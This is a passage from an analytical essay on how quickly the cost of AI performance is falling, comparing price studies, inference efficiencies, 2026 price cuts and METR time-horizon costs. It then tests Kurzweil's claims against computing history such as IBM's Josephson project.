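Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, could score 75 percent for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average decline.

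Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on the mathematics benchmarks. The declines were uneven over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price initially falls 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later it falls 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the logarithmic rate of decline slows evenly in between, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years and at most 22-fold in the next two. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

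Roodman and Bye also calculate that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computation did. They seem to be comparing logarithmic rates, because one-sixth of the natural logarithm of 13 is 0.43, which corresponds to growth of 53 percent a year in computation per dollar, close to Nordhaus's postwar figures. But their detailed AI data cover only three years, while their series for computation covers about six decades and ends in 2001. They have rougher evidence that AI prices fell at a similar pace from late 2021.

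### Other estimates

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat slower fall. Hans Gundlach also led the comparison of LSTMs and transformers. For this study, his team multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

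log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + b₂ × time

where s is the benchmark score. The middle term allows for better models costing more, and b₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

By this method, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on problems modelled on a school mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it came from only 13 data points and its range included a rise in price. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the overall rate as 5- to 10-fold a year.

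The highest estimates come from Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2025 measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index like one a statistical office might publish. Official indexes often follow the price of each existing product. This method misses most progress in AI, because providers seldom change a model's price and instead release a better model at a similar price. Following individual models from January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu found that prices fell by only 7 percent a year.

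Zhu therefore combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and estimated how list prices varied with it. In logarithms, the average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while the gains in their capability were worth 0.58 a year. The price at constant capability so changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of 40 percent a year (95 percent range, 10 to 59 percent). Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index of prices at constant capability didn't fall between January and July 2026.

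The table converts the estimates to the same terms.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | About three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Answers from the cheapest model at a given score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs at a given score, models with the best value | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
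| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, all listed models | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Cottier and colleagues measure only the price per token. A recent reasoning model may match GPT-4 at a tiny price per token but write many more tokens, so the cost of an answer falls less than the price per token. They also used far fewer models than Gundlach and colleagues, who had nearly ten times as many for each benchmark.

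The choice of milestone matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that new levels of performance get cheaper fastest. The average rate of decline therefore depends on how many recent milestones it includes, and the fastest declines that Cottier and colleagues found were all recent.

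Zhu's index covers the whole market rather than just the cheapest offers, and it gives every listing similar weight, even if hardly anyone buys the model. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell 7-fold a year without weights and 22-fold when weighted by the tokens customers used. Zhu warns against assuming that the gap is the same size in the full market.

Averaging cannot account for the whole gap, though. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that was more capable than three-quarters of those on sale in January 2025, and it fell only 57 percent a year, or 2.3-fold. Zhu's data leave out the savings when newer models need fewer tokens for the same answer, and the discounts that providers often give but don't show in their price lists.

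Zhu's estimates of the price of a completed task were too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell, so they don't contradict Roodman's result. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the lowest cost in Roodman's data.

The price of doing a well-defined task plausibly falls 5- to 13-fold a year for customers who always switch to the cheapest model that can do it, but those who stay with one model see almost none of that decline.

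### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in price into three parts. They first looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fall faster across all models than across open-weight ones, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using Rahman's estimate that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30 percent a year.

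| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Thinner margins (first row divided by second) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first row is the product of the last three factors. With Epoch's more recent figure for hardware, a gain of 49 percent a year, the last row would change only slightly, to about 3.1. The split between margins and technology is less certain, because the ranges for the two groups of models overlap and open-weight models may improve at a different pace for technical reasons.

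Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is one of several methods that contribute to the threefold yearly gain from better models and software. A model with a tenth as many weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic and memory reading for each token. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that below some size, a model probably can't be a capable general agent, however well its developers distill it.

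Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only some of their weights for each token. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them to use. Du notes that DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. The provider still has to keep all 671 billion in memory. When it serves many users at once, it also saves less on reading weights from memory, because different users' tokens use different experts.

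Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at medium and high scores. Ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores and stopped improving at about 60 percent on GPQA Diamond. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

Providers can also shrink the key-value cache, the stored results that fill a chip's memory during long conversations. They can store its numbers in fewer bits, let several parts of the network share the same keys and values, or use only some of the earlier tokens to compute each new one. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model on one H100, the remaining memory held the caches of seven conversations. If the provider compresses each cache to a quarter of its size, 30 conversations fit. The chip still reads about 80 gigabytes for each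 round of tokens, but each round now produces 30 tokens instead of seven, so each token costs less than a quarter as much.

Speculative decoding gets more tokens from each reading of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, as it would process a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and then adds one token of its own. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance. The average number of tokens per reading is then

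1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

The method works because a chip's arithmetic units are usually idle while data arrives from memory, so checking extra tokens adds little time. It helps less when a provider already serves enough users at once to keep those units busy.

Newer models may also need less reasoning to reach the same answer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token from GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much. Comparing only the price per token would therefore make AI seem to have become more expensive. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to a fall of about fivefold a year.

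Shorter reasoning also keeps the cache smaller, so writing half as many tokens takes less than half as much reading from the cache.

Agents work through a task in many steps, so they benefit from caching, which stores text they have already processed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens that it must reread at every later step. It reads 210,000 tokens in total, of which only 20,000 are new. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal price, so the agent's input costs as much as 39,000 ordinary tokens, a saving of 81 percent.

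### What benchmark scores leave out

Models with the same benchmark score may differ in ability. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. If a small model matches a large one on GPQA Diamond but fails more often on unfamiliar work, the price of a given level of ability has fallen less than the price of that score.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. Zhu tested for this by checking whether newer models did better on a benchmark than their results elsewhere would predict. Zhu could run the test on nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the scale, and six of the nine showed suspicious differences between models released in different years. Exposure to the questions could explain these differences, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

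Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated rate at which prices fell. The estimate dropped from 40 to 29 percent a year in Zhu's main analysis, and from 59 to 32 percent in a version that treated the capability scores as exact. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, as well as on which is better. If capability has really improved less, the price of a given level of capability has also fallen less.

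Benchmarks also leave out the work of checking and correcting answers. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader named Mira argued that businesses pay for retries, checks and human approval, so the full cost of finished work probably falls much more slowly than the price of the AI. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't improve limits the total saving. If a task needs 30 cents of AI and $5 of human checking, making the AI 725 times cheaper cuts the total from $5.30 to just over $5, or by less than 6 percent. Better models could also need less checking, but the fixed-level price doesn't measure that.

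### The price cuts of 2026

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. OpenAI said it was passing on savings from more efficient systems (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). The price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three models, stayed the same, and customers could pay double to have it run up to 2.5 times as fast.

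The savings OpenAI had disclosed were much smaller than Luna's price cut. A day earlier, the company had announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent and that better speculative decoding had made token generation at least 15 percent more efficient (江, 2026, *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*). Even if these gains were separate, generating 15 percent more tokens for 80 percent of the cost would lower the cost per token by only about 30 percent. The rest of the price cut must have come from other savings, a lower profit margin or selling the model at a loss.

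The cut in Luna's output price, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, probably explains part of the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye probably used the new price, because at the old one $0.0004 would buy fewer than 70 tokens, too few for much reasoning. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year.

OpenAI reduced prices again on September 22. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that GPT-6 Luna did better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Luna at no more than half the price, costing $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI credited improvements in inference and caching. The output price of its cheapest model had fallen by a factor of 12 in less than two months. Anthropic had also announced price cuts in August.

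The average prices customers pay also fell, but by much less. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token. Its index fell 48 percent between late February and October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). A broader index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54 percent from its peak in late May, to less than $1 per million tokens.

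Neither index measures the price of a fixed level of reasoning, because customers also changed what they bought. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. If those models cost $2 per million tokens and all others cost $0.40, that shift would lower the average price by about 10 percent even if no provider changed its prices. Growing use of cached text also lowers the average.

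### Prices below cost

Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that falling prices may partly reflect subsidies, because investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses. If a company charges less than an answer costs to produce, its prices make AI seem cheaper to run than it is.

A company can lose money overall even when its prices cover the cost of inference. If it earns $10 billion from customers, spends $6 billion running its models for them and $8 billion training new ones, it loses $4 billion but still makes money on the answers it sells. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but that total doesn't separate training from serving customers. To tell whether prices cover inference, an outsider would need to know how much each model costs to run, which the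 companies keep private.

Subsidies also affect the rate at which prices fall only if the subsidies change. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs. For subsidies to explain much of Roodman's trend, they would have had to grow enormously. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies had charged the full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, the cost would still have fallen 220-fold, or sixfold a year.

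Prices of open-weight models offer a partial check on whether falling prices reflect falling costs, because many of the companies that run these models compete on price and have no training costs to recover. These prices fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, so most of the long-run decline probably reflects lower costs. A single price cut such as Luna's is much weaker evidence of lower costs, because a company can cut a price fivefold without reducing its costs.

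## The cost of running the most capable AI systems

The frontier cost is the cost of running the most capable models on the hardest tasks they can do. Customers who need the best available answer pay it because they can't wait for prices to fall. The frontier cost can rise even while the cost of every fixed level of performance falls, because newer models attempt harder tasks and use more tokens to finish them.

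Suppose the price per token falls fivefold each year, and each year's best model can solve a new problem that takes 20 times as many tokens as the previous year's problem.

| | Tokens needed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Problem A | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.004 |
| Problem B | 200,000 | unsolved | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Problem C | 4 million | unsolved | unsolved | $1.60 |

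Once a model can solve a problem, the cost of solving it falls by a factor of five each year. But the cost of solving the hardest problem that models can handle rises fourfold each year, from $0.10 to $1.60 over two years. Problem C might have been unsolvable in the first year, even with more spending. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

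AI becomes less competitive with human labor only if its cost grows faster than the amount of human work it does. If a model moves from jobs that take a person one hour and cost $3 to run to jobs that take a person eight hours and cost $24, it still costs the same share of the wages it replaces.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-known expensive frontier result is the score that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved on the ARC-AGI-1 test in December 2024. Solving the test's puzzles requires working out a rule from a few examples, which most people find easy. The scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models had risen from 0 percent in 2020 to only 5 percent in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of spending.

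| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The larger run cost $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, so each additional solution cost about $38,000.

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 a puzzle. In 2025 it raised that estimate to possibly $30,000, based on the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The figures in the table use the price of o3-pro, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

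Nineteen months after o3's result, a Chinese model beat it at a cost of $0.02 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model, dated July 31, 2026, scored 89 percent. The model was about 230,000 times cheaper than o3's larger run and 250 times cheaper than a person. Much of the drop from o3's larger run reflects the waste in that run, which made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Compared with o3's smaller run, the cost fell 1,300-fold, or about 86-fold a year, and the score was higher.

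As on other benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score may have fallen further than the price of the ability it is meant to measure, because developers had time to prepare for this kind of puzzle. OpenAI had already trained o3 on three-quarters of the test's public training set.

By then, the most capable models were being tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which they explore unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in a run that cost about $19,000 in total, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is about 4 percent of the cost of o3's larger run, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

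In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra cost less to run at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort because it needed fewer actions to solve each game. It scored 38.6 percent for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for $26,000 at maximum effort. In a different setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 98.6 percent for $17,000 at maximum effort.

### Record scores on ordinary benchmarks

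The cost of the best results did rise on three more conventional benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning. Longer tasks can't explain it, because the questions on each benchmark stayed the same.

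The range is wide partly because few models set records, leaving only five to seven per benchmark in the study's samples. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs were flatter when they looked at all models. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores came from higher spending. Among the models that offered the best value, adjusting for cost reduced the rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on mathematics and software. In mathematics, $0.10 bought about the same score as $1 had three months earlier.

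### Ord's hourly-cost argument

Benchmark costs don't show how AI compares with human labor, because few people are paid to answer benchmark questions. METR's tests make the comparison easier. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR lets each model keep working until more spending stops helping, so the time horizon measures capability with little regard to cost.

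The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that this is incomplete. Since GPT-2, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If costs rose faster than time horizons, METR's trend would be "showing what is possible, but not what is practical".

Ord therefore calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its time horizon by the length of that horizon. He took his numbers from a METR chart of time horizons against spending per task. Suppose a model reaches a horizon of six minutes at $1 per task, one hour at $5 and two hours at $40. Its hourly cost is $10 at six minutes, $5 at one hour and $20 at two hours.

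The hourly cost is lowest at a horizon of one hour, which Ord calls the model's sweet spot. Beyond that, the horizon grows proportionally more slowly than spending. He also marks a saturation point, where spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

The table gives some of his results. The middle column shows the sweet spots of Grok 4 and o3, and tasks of about 45 minutes for GPT-5.

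| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer could do for $180, and it would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical uses of AI agents would fall further behind the trend.

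Ord considered this moderate evidence and listed several weaknesses. METR's page suggested that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older model, o1, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been several times cheaper than they appeared. The chart covered few models, and some gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, which hid any earlier progress. The threshold for the saturation point was arbitrary. He also hadn't plotted hourly costs against release dates, which is the most direct way to show that they rise over time.

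### A reply from METR's task data

In 2026 a reply to Ord used METR's public data on individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. For each successful run, it divided the estimated token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks close to each model's time horizon, the most capable models typically cost about 3 percent as much as a person. This share did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

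The reply then tested what would happen if companies refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of what a human would cost. It measured the longest tasks that a model had at least a 50 percent chance of completing within that limit. The length of these tasks doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits as low as one thirty-second of the human cost. Strict limits ruled out some models, but enough others met them to keep the pace almost unchanged.

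The two analyses differ so much mainly because Ord divided a maximum budget by a mid-range task length. For its chart, METR sets the same spending limit for every task and counts a run as a failure if it hits the limit. METR then estimates the horizon from results on tasks of all lengths, so an expensive success on a very long task raises the estimate.

Suppose a model spends $2 on each two-hour task it solves and $20 on each eight-hour task, and reaches a two-hour horizon only if its eight-hour successes count. Its actual costs are $1 and $2.50 an hour. But the spending limit per task has to be $20 to include the eight-hour successes, and dividing that by the two-hour horizon gives $10 an hour, four times the actual hourly cost of the eight-hour tasks.

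In METR's data, GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on each one- to two-hour task it solved, while Ord's method requires a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length. By the reply's estimate, the method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, an apparent rise in cost from one model to the next may not be real.

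The reply has its own selection problem. Among tasks of a given length, models are more likely to solve the ones that are easy for them, which are also cheap. The 3 percent figure therefore applies to work AI does well, and other tasks of the same length could cost much more.

Failed attempts also cost money. A model that succeeds half the time averages one failure per success. If a failure costs as much as a success, the total cost per success is 6 percent of the cost of human labor, and if a failure costs five times as much, it is 18 percent. Including failures raised the figures for OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failed attempts were expensive, but there was still no upward trend. Like benchmark prices, the figures exclude the cost of human checking and correction.

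The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in METR's estimates of human working time could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 3 percent figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7 percent. The trend in horizons is more reliable than their absolute length, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

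The task data are better evidence than Ord's chart on whether AI is becoming more expensive relative to people, because they use the cost of actual runs. But they are much weaker evidence that AI could do a typical job for 3 percent of a worker's wages.

### When people are better value

Diminishing returns matter more for work with no natural end, such as making a program as fast as possible. For such work, METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than AI. It tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

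The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated participants needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

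METR warns that the human cost is very uncertain. The study also tested models working alone, although researchers usually work with AI, and newer models were already out by then. Still, the results fit Ord's curves, in which AI is good value at small budgets and gains less and less from larger ones.

### How long high costs last

Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that even if a new ability starts out too expensive, its price can fall quickly. Ord's analysis covers only models that were among the most capable when they came out, so it doesn't show how cheaply later models can do the same work. Denain imagines an AI that can perfectly copy a complex web interface for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the lower end of his estimate, the job costs $2,000 after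 two years.

At these rates, an ability that starts at ten times the cost of human labor would become competitive after 12 to 17 months. The delay would keep growing, as Ord predicted, only if each new generation of abilities started at a higher multiple of human cost or if prices fell more slowly. METR's task data show no sign that the starting multiple is rising, but Denain considers it possible that price declines will slow.

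Recent prices support his view. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of benchmarks at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This was less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and cost 20 percent less per token.

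Denain agrees with Ord that the most demanding uses will remain expensive at first. Reinforcement learning, in which models practice on problems and learn from their successes, helps them with harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Unlike training, those outputs cost money every time someone uses the model.

Ord had also argued that developers can't easily replace this spending with more training. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference raised its score in competition mathematics from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through training would take about 10,000 times as much computation. Denain doubts this figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the computation axis, and because training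 methods have probably improved since.

### After METR's November 2026 results

Time horizons have grown much longer since Ord wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow about tenfold a year. The cost of a task at the horizon could therefore also rise tenfold a year without making AI more expensive relative to people.

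At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer would cost $3,240 for 27 hours of work. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so it would have to produce 81 million tokens to cost as much. That is more than o3 used in all 1,024 attempts at an ARC-AGI puzzle. If the model cost 3 percent as much as the engineer, the task would cost about $100. Nobody can infer the actual cost from the time horizon alone, but Ord's claim that AI agents were approaching the cost of human labor now looks unlikely for tasks of this kind.

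His claim that hourly costs were rising exponentially has also lost most of its support, because it depended on a method that exaggerates some costs more than others. But he was right that a time horizon doesn't measure cost, and that the last gains a model can make are often very expensive. Gundlach and colleagues' record-setting runs and o3's $38,000 puzzles are examples of such expensive gains.

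The November results weaken the case that people are better value than AI at optimization, because public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. AI does worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

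Spending more is less likely to help with such work, because no automatic check can pick out the best of many attempts. METR cites research in which, without such a check, common methods for choosing the best attempt stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

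## What the cases share and where they differ

Kurzweil claims that when one way of computing reaches its limit, another replaces it and exponential growth continues. The table lists eight cases for testing this claim. The third column gives the number of years from the first demonstration of the new technology to its wide use.

| Barrier | What got past it | Years to wide use | Did the old rate return? | What kept improving |
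|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and failures of vacuum tubes | Transistors | 13 | Not at first: a jump, then slower growth | Computations per joule |
| Wiring separate parts by hand | Integrated circuits | 10 | Yes | Components per chip, computations per joule |
| Heat and cost of bipolar mainframes | CMOS chips | 31 | Yes, after three to five years | Computation per dollar |
| Power density | Several cores on a chip | 1, from decision to main products | No | Transistors per chip, work done in parallel |
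| Coarseness of light | Water immersion, multiple patterning, EUV | 33 for EUV | For density, mostly; for cost per transistor, no | Transistor density |
| Slower gains in general-purpose chips | Chips for matrix arithmetic | Gradual, since about 2012 | Partly | Arithmetic per dollar |
| Too many steps in known methods | Better algorithms | Varies | There was no steady rate | Steps needed, for some problems |
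| LSTMs' one-token-at-a-time training | Transformers | About 3 | The record is too short to tell | Computation needed for training |

The price of AI reasoning has no row of its own because it combines several of these changes with changes in profit margins.

### Testing Kurzweil's claim

The early cases support Kurzweil best. CMOS and EUV both existed long before manufacturers had to rely on them. The integrated circuit is the main exception, since nobody had built one when the wiring problem became pressing. Customers with urgent needs also paid for much of the development. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the Air Force for early integrated circuits, and chipmakers for part of the work on EUV.

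Kurzweil's explanation, that an approaching limit creates pressure to find a successor, fits less well. GPUs came from computer graphics, and AI developers adopted them because they happened to suit matrix arithmetic. A large industry with many products may already have a useful replacement even if nobody was looking for one.

The measure that improves also changes from row to row. If improvement in any measure counts as continued growth, the claim that growth continues can hardly fail. Kurzweil preferred computing speed per unit of cost, because it captures every kind of improvement in a computer's design. By that measure, his forecast was too high. His 2001 formula implies that the speed $1,000 could buy would rise about 4.3-million-fold between 2000 and 2023.

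The actual gain was probably closer to 50,000-fold. The processors Coyle and Hampton studied improved about 9.5-fold per dollar between 2000 and 2005. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites research by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which found that the price-performance of GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every two years. At that rate, it would have improved 512-fold in the 18 years after 2005. The same research found that shorter number formats and other specialization added up to another factor of ten. The product of these gains is about 90 times smaller than the forecast. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take 13 years.

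The hardware cases don't support Kurzweil's further claim that the time a paradigm shift takes was halving every decade. Transistors took 13 years to go from first demonstration to wide use. EUV was first demonstrated 39 years after the transistor, so at Kurzweil's rate it should have taken less than a year, but it took 33 years. New software can spread much faster, as the transformer did, because it needs no new factories.

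Each step in hardware also took more effort. Bloom and colleagues found that an 18-fold increase in the chip industry's research effort only kept transistor density growing at the same rate. In Kurzweil's model, by contrast, growing expenditure makes progress accelerate.

The power limit is the clearest evidence against the claim. The growth in single-core speed ended around 2003, and more than 20 years later no new kind of switch has restored it. Multicore chips made up for only part of the loss.

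### IBM's Josephson computer

A list of successful replacements makes replacement look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out the technologies that companies developed and then abandoned. One of the most expensive was IBM's attempt to build a computer from superconductors, which carry current without resistance when very cold.

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Pairs of electrons can cross the insulator without resistance. If the current becomes too strong, a small voltage appears across the junction, and a circuit can use the states with and without a voltage as 0 and 1. In the mid-1960s, IBM's Juri Matisoo made junctions that switched in less than a nanosecond. He used equipment left over from the cryotron, an earlier superconducting switch that IBM had also abandoned.

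According to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), the National Security Agency wanted faster computers for breaking Soviet codes and agreed in 1972 to pay a quarter of the project's cost. In 1982 National Geographic described a refrigerated computer, its circuits the size of a grapefruit, that would run ten times as fast as the best machines of the day. By then the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. In total, IBM and the agency spent roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars (Mody, 2016).

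In 1980 an IBM committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar silicon chip that gave off the same heat. It also found problems with mass production. Every switch had to reset at the end of each clock cycle, and each reset had a small chance of failing. If 10,000 switches reset a billion times a second, even a failure rate of one in a billion billion causes an error about once a day.

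Twelve of the 15 members of an IBM task force voted to cancel the project at the end of 1980. Joseph Logue, one of the three who disagreed, thought poor management had made it impossible to judge the technology, and IBM gave him two years to evaluate it. A second study in 1983 was more negative than the first. Fixing the resets would make the chips slower, and the memory cells looked hard to shrink. Silicon had meanwhile improved more than IBM had expected, and the company canceled the project that September. A Japanese government program that ran until 1989 reached the same conclusion.

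The committee was right about Josephson junctions, but the bipolar chips it compared them with did reach a heat limit about ten years later. CMOS, another silicon technology, replaced the bipolar chips. Mody notes that Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson project, helped IBM switch to CMOS.

### Gallium arsenide in the Cray-3

Seymour Cray had been designing the world's fastest computers for decades when he began work on the Cray-3 in 1985. He wanted it to be 12 times as fast as his previous machine. He planned to use four times as many processors and to gain another factor of three from chips made of gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster than in silicon.

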